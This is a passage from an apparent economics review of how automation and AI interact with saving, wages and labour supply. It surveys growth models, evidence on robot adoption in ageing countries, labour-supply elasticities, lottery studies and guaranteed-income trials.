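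These results are for a closed economy. If only one country taxed robots, they might move abroad, and Gasteiger and Prettner think the policy would need most large economies to take part. They also cite work by Prettner and Holger Strulik in which a robot tax slows invention and leaves later generations poorer.

### Workers and capitalists

A model can also have both kinds of saver. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and Luigi Pasinetti developed theories in the 1950s and 1960s in which total saving depends on how income divides between wages and profits. Sasaki, Hagiwara and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Automation Affect Economic Growth and Income Distribution*, apply the idea to an economy with Gasteiger and Prettner's technology. Workers save a constant share of their income, and capitalists, who live entirely on capital income, save a larger one, s_c. The capitalists' wealth per person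 then grows at the rate

s_c R − (n + d)

where R is the return on capital before depreciation, n is population growth and d is depreciation. If this rate is positive, output per person grows for ever, whatever share workers save, and the gap between the two classes keeps widening. If both classes save too little, growth per person stops and the gap settles at a constant size.

With R at 12 per cent a year, n at 1 per cent and d at 5 per cent, capitalists must save more than half of their gross income. Most of that saving only replaces worn-out machines. Of the income left after depreciation, they need to save just over a seventh.

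In *Automation Technology, Economic Growth, and Income Distribution*, Sasaki replaces the fixed saving shares with saving choices, in a model that combines dynasties with overlapping generations. The workers' capital again stays constant, so lasting growth has to come from the capitalists. Suppose the economy with w = 3 also contains a few dynasties that discount the future at b = 0.6 and start with 0.1 units of capital per worker. Their wealth grows by 80 per cent each generation, and after five generations they own more than all the workers combined. A small group of patient owners would therefore be enough to end the stagnation, although they could take a century to make much difference.

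### When automation can pay for itself

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when an economy no longer needs workers' savings to continue automating. Besides ordinary capital and human work, their model includes artificial labour: AI systems and robots that do human work, but that people can own and build more of. A simplified version is

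Y = K^a J^(1−a), where J = [(1−f) L^ρ + f M^ρ]^(1/ρ)

M is the amount of artificial labour, and f is the share of tasks it performs. The parameter ρ, between 0 and 1, determines how easily people and artificial labour replace each other. In the full model, AI can also make people more productive in the tasks they keep.

Capital earns the share a of output. Artificial labour earns the share q of the rest, where q = f M^ρ / J^ρ, and workers earn what remains. Each kind of income has its own saving rate. Edhan and Hellman define automation breakaway as the point at which

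s_K × capital income + s_M × artificial-labour income ≥ maintenance + cost of the next advance

Maintenance keeps the existing capital and AI in working order. The next advance is the minimum increase in f that counts as continuing to automate. At a given pace, the cost of this advance doubles each time the share of tasks left to people halves. The condition doesn't include workers' savings, so a state that meets it could keep automating even if workers saved nothing.

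Breakaway can come long before full automation, while production still requires people. It can also come later than you would expect from the technology alone, if machines do almost everything but their owners spend most of the proceeds. It may not last, because the economy can go back to depending on workers if, as f increases, saving from non-wage income rises by less than the cost of the next advance.

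An advance in automation changes this saving through both the size of output and its division. The second effect can outweigh the first. Take a = 1/3, ρ = 1/2, L = 1 and M = 0.49, let owners save 40 per cent of both kinds of non-wage income, and let machines take over another tenth of all tasks:

| | f = 0.5 | f = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 95.3 |
| Capital income | 33.3 | 31.8 |
| Artificial-labour income | 27.5 | 32.5 |
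| Wages | 39.2 | 31.0 |
| Saving from non-wage income | 24.3 | 25.7 |

Output falls because there is too little artificial labour for the tasks it takes over. But artificial labour receives a larger share of that output, so saving from non-wage income rises by 1.4. The next advance also becomes 25 per cent more expensive. If it originally cost less than about 5.7, the extra saving covers the increase, and automation moves closer to paying for itself even though output has fallen.

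I doubt this would happen often in a competitive economy. Firms would have little reason to automate tasks if doing so reduced their output, unless they expected the machines to improve soon. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, firms can still give an automated task to a person, so further automation never lowers output. Edhan and Hellman instead set the required pace of automation from outside the model.

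Breakaway also doesn't mean that total saving has increased. If workers in the example saved 10 per cent of their wages, total saving would rise slightly, from 28.2 to 28.8. If they saved 40 per cent, like the owners, it would fall from 40 to 38.1.

More artificial labour always increases saving from non-wage income, but its effect on wages depends on how easily it replaces people. If the share of automated tasks stays constant, more artificial labour raises total wages when the elasticity of substitution is below 1/a (3 if a = 1/3) and lowers them when it is higher. Sasaki and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1.9 for robots and human labour in the United States. If that estimate applied to AI, building more AI would raise wages, and only its spread to new tasks would reduce them.

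Total wages can also shrink without pay falling in the remaining jobs. Edhan and Hellman treat a job as a bundle of core tasks and assume it needs a person until machines can do all of them. If every job had five core tasks, each automated independently, 41 per cent of jobs would still need a person when machines could do 90 per cent of tasks, falling to 5 per cent of jobs when machines could do 99 per cent of tasks. Near full automation, jobs and total wages shrink at similar rates, so average pay per remaining job need not fall. Workers' contribution to investment still disappears, because it depends on total wages.

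In the last part of the paper, investors choose how much to rely on workers' savings, which cost more to use than their own funds. They may start relying on them less while the savings are still worth having, because they expect wages to fall and cutting back quickly later would be expensive. Edhan and Hellman don't fit their model to data, so they can't say how near any real economy is to breakaway.

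### How much saving keeps wages rising

Saving also affects wages directly, because people are worth more to firms when they have more capital to work with. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, wages depend on a race between automation, which crowds people into fewer tasks, and the accumulation of capital. For a given level of technology,

w^σ is proportional to (Y/L) × (share of tasks not yet automated)

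where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Wages therefore rise as long as output per worker grows faster, in percentage terms, than the remaining human tasks disappear.

This implies a minimum saving rate. Suppose σ is one half, machines can do half of all tasks, capital earns a third of income and is worth three years of output, and 5 per cent of it wears out each year. If 2 per cent of the remaining tasks are automated each year, capital must grow by 2 per cent a year to keep wages from falling. The economy must then save at least 3 × (5 + 2) = 21 per cent of its output. If 10 per cent of the remaining tasks are automated each year, the minimum is 45 per cent, well above what most countries save.

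Fast automation could therefore start a downward spiral if workers did most of the saving. Once saving fell below the minimum, wages would drop, workers would save less, and the shortfall would grow. Owners could break the spiral by reinvesting their rising income.

Once the last task has been automated, the wage drops to what a unit of capital earns and stays there, whatever the saving rate. A household that lives forever can still choose to keep growing richer on capital income, but overlapping generations without bequests would stagnate again, as in Gasteiger and Prettner's model.

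### Who actually saves

Gasteiger and Prettner say the importance of their mechanism depends on how people accumulate wealth in practice, which is an empirical question. They don't claim that automation will end growth.

Sasaki and colleagues cite findings by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman (2016) that the richest 1 per cent in the United States save a larger share of their income than the next 9 per cent or the bottom 90 per cent, and that the difference has grown. Since the very rich own a great deal of capital, this is hard to reconcile with a model in which nobody saves out of capital income. It fits the two-class models better, although it does not show how much people would save out of an extra unit of profit.

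The wealth of high savers also matters more over time. Suppose they own 30 per cent of all capital and increase it by 3 per cent a year, while everyone else's stays constant. Total capital grows by 0.9 per cent in the first year. After 50 years it has doubled and is growing by about 2 per cent a year. The average household's behaviour today could therefore be a poor guide to saving after several decades of automation.

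Bequests could have the same effect even if most families left little. In the economy with w = 3, retired people as a group would need to leave just over a third of their wealth to keep capital growing, if their heirs kept all of it invested. These bequests could be unintentional, because people who don't know how long they will live often die with savings they meant to spend.

Companies can make up for the shortage of workers' savings by reinvesting profits, but this sustains growth only if some owners hold on to their shares, as wealthy families, university endowments and public investment funds often do. If everyone sells their shares to pay for retirement, the buyers are younger people, who can only pay out of their wages. Share prices then cannot keep up with the companies' growing stock of machines, and shareholders would prefer to receive the profits as dividends.

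A single country could also pay for machines with foreign capital. In the example, an extra unit of foreign capital per worker would raise domestic output by 3, but the whole return would go to its foreign owners. Wages would stay at 3, so local workers would save no more. Foreign capital also cannot solve the problem for the whole world, because somebody in another country has to save it first.

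## How labour supply changes the pace of automation

Automation affects wages, but wages also affect automation, because firms compare the cost of a worker with the cost of a machine. When people work more, work less or train for other jobs, they can change wages and therefore how quickly firms adopt machines.

### The adoption rule

A firm automates a task when a machine can produce a unit of output more cheaply than a worker can, so workers delay automation when they accept lower pay and hasten it when they leave and wages rise. If a worker earns 20 an hour and makes 10 units in that time, each unit costs 2, and a machine that makes them for 1.80 each will replace her. If she accepted 17 an hour, each unit would cost 1.70 and the firm would keep her. If enough of her colleagues left and the wage rose to 25, each unit would cost 2.50, and the firm would automate even if the machine made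 them for 2.40.

How long a pay cut delays a worker's replacement depends on how fast machines get cheaper. A 20 per cent cut delays it by about two years if the cost of machines falls by 10 per cent a year, but by four months if the cost halves every year.

Under the rule, labour supply does not affect adoption when machine productivity alone sets the wage. This happens once people and machines do the same task side by side, because firms will not pay more for one than for the other. If some workers then leave, machines replace them and the remaining workers' pay stays the same. Firms use more machines but have no new reason to automate other tasks. Barkan's wage equation is an example, since it does not include hours.

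Withdrawal can even reduce the number of machines if workers' savings pay for them, as in Gasteiger and Prettner's economy.

### Choosing what to automate

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have built models of directed automation, in which the cost of labour also affects what people invent. In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), researchers can automate existing tasks or create new ones in which people have an advantage. Automation makes labour cheaper relative to capital, which makes further automation less profitable and creating new tasks more profitable. Under some conditions, the two kinds of invention keep pace and human work does not disappear.

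Labour supply in that model is an increasing function of W/(RK), the wage divided by total capital income. The earlier condition for one worker's hours leads to a function of this kind. If η = 1 and a household consumes all its income, WL + RK, the condition becomes

ψ L^(1+1/φ) = WL / (WL + RK)

The right side is the labour share, so hours depend only on that. With φ = 0.5, a fall in the labour share from 60 to 45 per cent reduces hours by 9 per cent. The wage then falls by 40 per cent relative to capital income, compared with 45 per cent if hours were fixed. Because people work less, their labour stays a little more expensive, so the fall in the relative wage does less to slow further automation.

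*Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) uses a model of directed automation to study ageing. In the model, middle-aged workers do manual production tasks, older workers provide services, and machines are available at a fixed price. As the population ages, middle-aged workers become scarcer and their wage rises. Automating a task then saves more money, so inventors automate more tasks and more industries adopt the machines. The effect is strongest in industries that employ many middle-aged workers or whose tasks are easy to automate.

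Automation in one industry usually lowers the wage, which discourages automation in other industries. But if the productivity gains are large enough, it raises the wage and encourages other industries to automate too. The same economy could then settle at either a low or a high level of automation.

In this model, the cost of inventing a machine rises in proportion to the industry's sales, so the size of the market does not affect the decision to invent it. If the cost were fixed, market size would matter. If everyone worked 10 per cent less in the Cobb-Douglas economy with a = 1/3, the wage would rise by 3.6 per cent and output would fall by 6.8 per cent. Where a worker costs 2 a unit and a machine 1.80, the total saving from automation would rise by about 27 per cent. If the machine cost only 0.20, the total saving would fall by 3 per cent, because the higher wage would add little to an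 already large saving per unit, and there would be less output to use the machine for. Labour scarcity would therefore most encourage the invention of machines that are barely worth inventing, and might slightly discourage that of very cheap ones.

### Robots in ageing countries

In 2014, the United States had 8.4 industrial robots per thousand industrial workers, Germany had 17.1 and South Korea had 19.7. To see how much of such differences ageing can explain, Acemoglu and Restrepo compare the growth in robots between 1993 and 2014 across 60 countries. They measure ageing as the change from 1990 to 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to those aged 21 to 55, relying partly on forecasts.

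The estimated coefficient is 0.73 (standard error 0.22) after controlling for region, income, population, schooling and the initial age ratio. A country whose age ratio rises by 20 percentage points more than another's, roughly the difference between Germany and the United States, adds 0.15 more robots per thousand workers each year. Over the whole period, that is about three more robots per thousand workers, or half of the difference in adoption between the two countries.

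Robots could also affect ageing, for example by changing where migrants go. To account for this, Acemoglu and Restrepo predict ageing from birth rates between 1950 and 1984, which later robot adoption is unlikely to have influenced. The estimate rises slightly to 0.78.

Several other results support their explanation:

- Faster-ageing countries import more automated industrial machinery relative to other intermediate goods, but not more computers or vending machines.
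- An extra 20 points of ageing goes with about 24 per cent more robotics patents relative to other patents.
- Across 722 local labour markets in the United States, 10 points more ageing raises the chance of having a robot integrator, a firm that installs and maintains robots, by about 6 percentage points. The average chance is 20 per cent.
- Ageing before 1990 does not predict later robot adoption, while expected future ageing matters as much as current ageing. Firms that foresee a shortage of workers apparently start to automate before it arrives.

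This is strong evidence that a shortage of one kind of worker speeds up the automation of that worker's tasks, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if everybody worked less. In the model, both age groups supply a fixed amount of work, and in the data the effect comes from the age mix of the workforce, not its size. Once they account for ageing, Acemoglu and Restrepo find no relationship between population change and robot adoption.

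Some studies examine something closer to a change in labour supply. When the United States stopped admitting temporary Mexican farm workers, known as braceros, farms adopted mechanical harvesters and switched to crops that were easier to mechanise. During the 1980s, factories in American cities that received fewer low-skilled immigrants adopted more automation. Conversely, in a model fitted to American farming, stagnant wages slowed the spread of tractors before 1940.

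A labour shortage in one country can also speed up automation elsewhere. More than 80 per cent of the roughly 381,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2017 came from Germany and Japan. In an extension of Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, robots that a country develops because of its own ageing never reduce its wages, but they can reduce wages in countries that adopt them later. Workers in those countries could lose tasks to robots even if they accepted lower pay, because a labour shortage abroad made the robots worth developing.

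### When automation removes the first step of a career

Workers also choose which skills to acquire. GATE's default setting lets displaced workers move freely to the remaining tasks, but many of those tasks require experience that people can get only by doing junior work. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) shows that automating junior work can reduce both the supply of senior workers and the economy's output.

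People in their model work for two periods. In the traditional sector, everyone earns 1 in each period. In the modern sector, people must do junior work first and can do senior work only afterwards. Its output is

S^α (J + k)^(1−α)

where S is senior work, J is junior work by people and k is junior work by machines. The exponent α is above one half, so senior work pays better. Machines do a unit of junior work at a cost of χ. Firms start to use them when χ falls below 1−α, the junior wage without automation. After that, χ sets the junior wage and labour supply has no effect on it. The senior wage is α((1−α)/χ)^((1−α)/α), which rises as machines get cheaper, because each senior worker has more junior work to build on.

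A person of ability v earns v times these wages. With R as the return on savings between periods, she enters the modern sector if

v (junior wage + senior wage/R) ≥ 1 + 1/R

The table gives an example with α = 2/3 and R held at 2, which is about 3.5 per cent a year over 20 years.

| Machine's cost advantage at adoption | None | 10% | 30% | 62% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior wage | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.233 | 0.127 |
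| Senior wage | 0.667 | 0.703 | 0.797 | 1.079 |
| Sum of the two | 1.000 | 1.003 | 1.030 | 1.206 |
| Value when young | 0.667 | 0.651 | 0.632 | 0.667 |
| Ability needed to enter | 2.25 | 2.30 | 2.37 | 2.25 |

When machines become 10 per cent cheaper, total pay over a career hardly changes, but some of it comes later in life. People can earn interest on money they receive early, so the delay makes the career worth less to them and fewer enter it. At this interest rate, machines must be about 62 per cent cheaper before the career is worth as much as it was originally.

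Output falls because the people who leave the modern sector were producing more there than they do in the traditional sector. Before automation, the person who is just willing to enter the modern sector earns a total of 2.25 there, compared with 2 in the traditional sector. She needs the extra 0.25 to make up for waiting, and the economy loses that amount when she moves to the traditional sector. If the machine is only just worth adopting, junior pay falls by as much as senior pay rises, so no gain elsewhere offsets the loss. Larger cost savings raise total pay for those who stay, and output is eventually higher than before automation.

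Output rises at first because the economy still has senior workers who trained before automation, then falls once they retire.

The smaller supply of workers does not speed up automation here. At a given machine cost, firms want a fixed amount of junior work for each senior worker, so if 10 per cent fewer people enter the modern sector, firms eventually use 10 per cent fewer machines. The higher senior wage would give inventors a stronger reason to automate senior work too, but the basic model rules out such automation. Machines that did senior work would raise junior pay, so more people would choose these careers.

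Asriyan and colleagues find that the result requires constant returns to scale, junior and senior work that complement each other, and higher pay for experience. It still holds when careers are longer, when borrowing is limited, and when some people can go straight into senior jobs at lower productivity. Borrowing limits could make the fall in output larger or smaller, because they discourage training but reduce interest rates.

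The outcome is efficient in the economist's sense that no policy could prevent the decline without making somebody worse off. Workers who are already senior when automation is adopted receive higher pay without having accepted lower pay as juniors, and preventing automation would take that gain from them. Still, everyone who enters the modern sector after a barely profitable automation is worse off than before. Earlier papers that Asriyan and colleagues cite reach similar conclusions about lost skills by assuming that firms and trainees cannot write good contracts. Under that assumption, policy might be able to help without making anyone worse off.

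### How large the career effect might be

To estimate the size of the effect, Asriyan and colleagues apply their model to industrial robots in the United States. They treat people outside the labour force as the traditional sector and fit the model to 1980. By their measure, robots can do 21 per cent of tasks in junior occupations and 6 per cent in senior ones. If robots reduce the cost of these tasks by 30 per cent, total output, including work at home, rises by 2.6 per cent, compared with about 3.5 per cent without the move away from careers. GDP rises by only about half a per cent, and labour force participation falls by 4.5 percentage points.

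That last figure is suspiciously large. The share of American men aged 20 to 59 outside the labour force rose from 10.4 per cent in 1980 to 15.0 per cent in 2019. On that figure, robots alone would account for almost all of the increase, although Asriyan and colleagues accept that there were other causes. The figure may be so large partly because they use an interest rate of 10 per cent a year after inflation, which they base on consumer loans. At that rate, delaying pay by 20 years reduces its value to a young worker by 85 per cent, compared with 45 per cent at a rate of 3 per cent.

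Among American industries, employment fell further after 1980 where robots could do more of the work of younger employees relative to older ones. A difference of one standard deviation on this measure was associated with an extra decline of about 10 per cent. In these industries, the average age of workers also rose and individual workers' pay grew faster over time.

All of this fits the model, but employers could have caused much of it by hiring fewer young people. Evidence that young people turned down such careers while the jobs were still available would be more convincing.

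### Education

Prettner and Strulik (2017), in *The Lost Race Against the Machine*, let education respond to automation. In their model, research drives growth, and machines replace low-skilled workers but complement high-skilled ones. They predict that continued innovation will bring more automation, a higher skill premium (the extra pay high-skilled workers receive), more college graduates, greater inequality and a lower labour share.

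The prediction about graduates assumes that people go to college if the wage premium exceeds their personal cost of studying. Suppose these costs are spread evenly between zero and 100 per cent of a non-graduate's pay. If automation raises the premium from 50 to 60 per cent, the share of graduates rises from 50 to 60 per cent, and the low-skilled workforce shrinks by a fifth. Under the adoption rule, this would encourage firms to automate more low-skilled work, unless the cost of machines already determines the wage for that work. The extra graduates could also help to design and operate new machines, so education would probably speed up automation.

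A later version, *Innovation, Automation, and Inequality*, finds that it is difficult to raise the incomes of low-skilled people through redistribution. This is partly because taxing the premium leaves more people competing for low-skilled work. In the example, a tax that took back the extra 10 points of the premium would keep the share of graduates at 50 per cent.

Prettner and Strulik assume that machines complement skilled workers, which is truer of factory robots than of AI. If AI does the work graduates usually start with, the rewards for studying would come later in life, and by Asriyan and colleagues' mechanism that delay would discourage people from going to college. In Korinek, Jones and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, pay falls in cognitive occupations, which might reduce the number of graduates.

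### The supply of researchers

In models where ideas drive growth, the number of researchers affects how fast technology improves. A common version, associated with the economist Charles Jones, is

growth rate of A = c E / A^b

where A is the level of technology, E is research effort and c is a constant. A positive b means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. For growth to stay constant, effort has to rise as fast as A^b. In the long run, technology therefore grows at the growth rate of research effort divided by b.

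With b = 2 and research effort growing by 2 per cent a year, technology improves by 1 per cent a year. If all researchers permanently worked 10 per cent less, growth would drop to 0.9 per cent and then gradually recover, leaving technology about 5 per cent below its original path. If they instead cut their hours by 1 per cent every year, long-run growth would halve. A continuing decline in hours would therefore be much more harmful here than in the Cobb-Douglas model with given technology, where losing researchers would matter no more than losing other workers.

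AI weakens this link by adding research effort that does not depend on people's hours. Let f be the share of research tasks that AI does, H human effort and M the effort of AI systems, with

E = H^(1−f) M^f

Suppose M grows by 20 per cent a year. The table shows long-run growth in technology, again with b = 2.

| Share of research tasks done by AI | Human effort grows 2% a year | Human effort grows 1% a year |
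|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Half | 5.5% | 5.25% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 9.05% |

People could remain more important than this if research tasks were harder to substitute for one another, as production tasks are in GATE. Human researchers would then limit progress until AI could do every research task.

Whether researchers would work less in the meantime depends on how they are paid. If a researcher doubled her consumption because her shares rose in value, while her salary stayed the same, she would work 29 per cent less with η = 1 and φ = 0.5. If her salary also doubled, because AI made the remaining human tasks more valuable, she would work the same hours as before.

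The number of experienced researchers also depends on whether beginners can still find work. If AI took over junior research and fewer people trained, a shortage of senior researchers might not appear for 10 or 20 years. The shortage would slow progress if AI still could not do senior researchers' work by then.

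## What labour economics has measured

Most of the worked examples so far use a Frisch elasticity of 0.5 and a value of 1 or 2 for η, which governs how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The evidence supports these values of η fairly well but points to a lower Frisch elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.25, the researcher whose shares doubled her consumption would cut her hours by 16 per cent instead of 29.

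Workers' responses to pay are hard to measure because pay usually changes together with something else. People who like working may train longer and earn more as a result. In a boom, employers raise wages but also hire people who already wanted a job. Economists therefore look for changes in take-home pay that neither workers nor employers caused, such as tax reforms. To measure the effect of wealth, they study people who receive money by chance.

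### Tax holidays and wage subsidies

Iceland did not tax the income people earned in 1987, so take-home pay per hour was higher that year than in the years around it. Chetty, Guren and colleagues (2011), in *Does Indivisible Labor Explain the Difference Between Micro and Macro Elasticities?*, used this tax break to test Richard Rogerson and Johanna Wallenius's model of working lives. People in the model care little about which years they work, so many take a job when pay is temporarily high. Employment in Iceland rose, but only a fifth as much as the model predicted.

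The model also did badly on a Canadian experiment that offered randomly chosen welfare recipients a temporary subsidy for working. Without the subsidy, an average single parent in a full-time job kept 26 per cent of her earnings, because she lost most of her welfare payments. The subsidy raised that share to about 83 per cent. The model predicted nearly four times the actual response. It came closer for a lasting change in pay, the 1994 expansion of the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the earnings of low-income Americans.

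Chetty and colleagues collected fifteen studies of how externally caused changes in pay affected whether people worked at all. The estimated participation elasticities range from 0.13 to 0.43, with a mean of 0.28. Most of the studies look at groups with low employment, such as single mothers and people near retirement. These groups respond more than others, so the average elasticity for the whole population is probably lower.

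The table combines these results with estimates of how many hours people work once they have a job. It also shows what economists infer from whole economies.

| Type of wage change and evidence | Hours of people in work | Participation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting (Hicksian), studies of individuals | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Lasting (Hicksian), comparisons of countries with different taxes | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
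| Temporary (Frisch), studies of individuals | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| Temporary (Frisch), needed to explain business cycles | 0.54 | 2.77 | 3.31 |

The two kinds of evidence give similar estimates for lasting changes but sharply different ones for temporary changes. The figure in the last row is based on the assumption that employment falls in a recession because people prefer not to work while pay is low. Measured wages may understate how much pay varies over the business cycle, because the mix of people in work also changes. Correcting for this would halve the required total to about 1.7, which is still twice the estimate from studies of individuals.

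The figure of 0.33 for hours in the first row is corrected for the difficulty of changing hours. The fifteen or so studies behind it find an average of only 0.15, but most of them involve small tax changes, and many workers would have to find a new job to change their hours. With an elasticity of one third, a worker who ignores a 10 per cent wage cut is worse off by only about 0.2 per cent of her earnings than if she had adjusted her hours, and few people would change jobs to avoid that. If she ignored a 50 per cent cut, the loss would be about 5 per cent of her original earnings, which might well be enough to make her change jobs. Automation that halved wages could therefore produce a larger response, relative to the size of the wage change, than any of these tax reforms.

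### Correcting for unpublished results

Theory rules out a negative Frisch elasticity, so a researcher who finds one may suspect a mistake and leave it out. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.1 and each study has a standard error of 0.2. About three studies in ten would produce a negative estimate by chance. If nobody reported those, the average of the rest would be 0.2, twice the true value. If journals also published only statistically significant results, every published estimate would be at least 0.39.

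Elminejad, Havranek and colleagues (2024), in *Intertemporal Substitution in Labor Supply*, looked for selective reporting in 709 estimates of the hours response and 762 of the participation response. Both sets average about 0.5. Without selective reporting, precise and imprecise studies should find the same elasticity on average, but in the participation data, estimates are about 0.14 higher for each 0.1 increase in the standard error.

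Research design affects the estimates about as much. The average participation elasticity is 0.21 in studies that use natural experiments, such as tax holidays, and 0.58 in the others. Many of the others cannot distinguish people who chose to stop working from people who were laid off.

Elminejad and colleagues use 23 characteristics of the studies to estimate what a precise, well-designed study would find. The brackets contain 95 per cent confidence intervals.

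| Group | Hours of people in work | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.24 (−0.03 to 0.52) | 0.03 (−0.24 to 0.30) |
| Women | 0.27 (−0.01 to 0.55) | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.35) |
| Men | 0.17 (−0.09 to 0.43) | −0.02 (−0.34 to 0.29) |
| Prime age (25 to 55) | 0.15 (−0.09 to 0.40) | −0.09 (−0.42 to 0.23) |
| Over 55 | 0.25 (−0.09 to 0.59) | 0.14 (−0.10 to 0.39) |

Elminejad and colleagues recommend a total elasticity of about 0.25 for a model with a single representative worker. The US Congressional Budget Office uses 0.4, and a large study of Swiss tax holidays found only 0.025. Deciding which studies are well designed involves judgement, and the intervals are wide enough to allow a total slightly above 0.5. But an elasticity of 2 or 3, which some business-cycle models require, looks very hard to defend. Elminejad and colleagues also find that papers with larger elasticities attract more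 citations, perhaps because they are more useful to people who build such models.

A lower Frisch elasticity roughly halves the responses to expected automation in the earlier examples. At a 10 per cent interest rate, a worker who expects her wage to fall by 20 per cent would plan to work 7 per cent less next year than this year, rather than 13 per cent less. The worker who expects no income in the second half of her life would work 15 per cent more beforehand, rather than 26 per cent more. The future shareholder, who expects three times her present earnings, would work 15 per cent less, rather than 27 per cent less.

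### Two estimates that do not fit together

In the standard model, the Hicksian elasticity is always smaller than the Frisch elasticity. Chetty and colleagues' total Hicksian elasticity of 0.58 therefore cannot describe the same preferences as a total Frisch elasticity of 0.25.

Much of the difference arises because Chetty and colleagues correct for the difficulty of changing hours. Elminejad and colleagues instead measure what people do, including when they fail to notice a tax change or cannot get the hours they want. Without the correction, Chetty and colleagues' total would be 0.40. They also suspect that their participation figure is too high, because of publication bias and because the studies concentrate on responsive groups.

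Which figure a modeller should use depends on the size and duration of the wage change. The lower figure suits a brief or modest change, such as might occur in the early years of automation. If wages fell a lot and stayed low, people would have more reason to adjust how much they work despite the frictions involved, and a Hicksian elasticity of around 0.5 seems possible. That would require a Frisch elasticity of at least 0.5, and of 1 if η equals 1.

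### Lottery winners

A person who wins a lottery becomes richer while her wage stays the same, so any change in her work is a pure income effect. Economists usually report how much her earnings fall for each extra unit of unearned income.

In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2015) studied a large sample of Swedish lottery players. Winners' earnings fell at once and stayed lower. Using a model of working lives fitted to these responses, they estimate that an extra 100 kronor of wealth reduces a person's earnings over the rest of their life by 11 kronor on average. In another version of the paper, they estimate a reduction of 17 kronor for a 20-year-old and 4 kronor for a 60-year-old, who has fewer working years left.

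The American response looks much larger. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) linked lottery wins to administrative records and found that each extra dollar of unearned income reduces a household's earnings by about 50 cents in the same period. The household also pays 10 cents less tax on its earnings, so it has 60 cents more to spend.

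Part of the gap between the two countries comes from different definitions. Suppose a woman ten years from retirement wins 100,000, spends it evenly over 20 years and earns 2,500 less each year until she retires. Her earnings fall by 50 for every 100 of the prize she spends while working, but by only 25 over her lifetime for every 100 she won. A growth model with yearly decisions needs the first number, and a model with one working period needs the second.

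Both sets of results come from lottery players, who may be unusual and who tend to have higher incomes than the people a guaranteed income would be meant to help.

### Guaranteed-income trials

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that technological job losses could make a universal basic income necessary, and he helped to fund one of the largest trials of the idea. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Two charities in Illinois and Texas paid $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes, and $50 a month to another 2,000 for comparison. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their average household income before the trial was about $29,900. The larger payment raised that by 40 per cent.

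People who received the larger payment worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the comparison group, and their employment rate was 4.1 percentage points lower. Their own income, not counting the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower, or 16 cents for each extra dollar they received. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. Total household income, not counting the payments, was lower by about 28 cents for each extra dollar.

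The estimated fall in employment was 2.3 percentage points using surveys alone and 6.6 using employers' reports to the state. The preferred estimate of 4.1 combines the two sources, so it is less precise than it looks. The employers' reports leave out gig work, but Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that people had moved into it.

Most of the response came from people who left their main job or took longer to find one, and relatively little came from shorter hours within a job. Before the trial, 44 per cent of employed participants would have preferred more or fewer hours. Many employers offer low-paid workers only a fixed schedule, like the 40-hour job in the reservation-wage example.

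Recipients spent the extra time mainly on leisure. They showed more interest in starting a business, but there was no clear increase in the number who did so. The payments had no significant overall effect on education, although the estimates were somewhat more positive for people in their twenties. Hourly pay among those in work did not improve, and the data rule out a gain of more than 58 cents. Supporters of cash payments often hope for gains in all three areas, because the security could let people train, start a business or wait for a better job.

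That last result bears on the claim that transfers raise reservation wages, the lowest wages people will accept. Recipients' spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the comparison group's 7.8 months, so they may have become choosier at first. But if their reservation wages had risen much, those who took jobs should have earned noticeably more.

The trial also provides a check on Barkan's milder case, in which a grant to workers worth a tenth of output raises the reservation wage by 10 per cent. If the market wage did not change, the grant would raise workers' incomes by 20 per cent and cut their hours by 10 per cent, or about 5 per cent for each 10 per cent rise in income. In the trial, a 10 per cent rise in income reduced hours by about 1.6 per cent. Even in the milder case, then, Barkan's workers are about three times as responsive to unearned income as the trial's participants.

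### What the smaller pilots add

Many American cities have also run trials. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, count 122 between 2017 and 2025, with more than 40,000 recipients. In the thirty that assigned payments at random and published employment results, employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points, which seems to contradict the larger trial.

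Most of the thirty studies were too small to detect an effect of the likely size. Half paid 151 people or fewer. With groups of that size and an employment rate of about one half, chance alone could move the measured effect by 11 percentage points in either direction. The studies also lost track of 37 per cent of participants on average, and those who stopped answering surveys may have differed from those who continued.

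In the four pilots that paid at least 500 people, employment fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points. A 10 per cent rise in income reduced employment by 1.8 per cent. Vivalt and colleagues report a similar 1.9 per cent, but their trial is one of the four, so the two estimates are not independent. Another of the four, in Los Angeles, lost 55 per cent of its original sample.

### From income effects to model parameters

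These results can be turned into values for the condition that determines a worker's hours. At a constant wage, a 1 per cent rise in her consumption reduces her hours by ηφ per cent. If she starts with no other income, each extra unit of unearned income then reduces her earnings by

ηφ / (1 + ηφ)

The denominator accounts for her lower earnings, which cancel part of the rise in consumption. The table applies this formula to each study, using the after-tax figure for American lottery winners and ignoring taxes in the other rows, so it should only be a rough guide.

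| Study | Earnings lost per extra unit | ηφ | η if φ = 0.25 | Fall in hours if consumption doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cesarini and colleagues, lifetime | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 8% |
| Vivalt and colleagues, individual | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.8 | 12% |
| Vivalt and colleagues, household | 0.28 | 0.39 | 1.6 | 24% |
| Golosov and colleagues, after tax | 0.40 | 0.67 | 2.7 | 37% |

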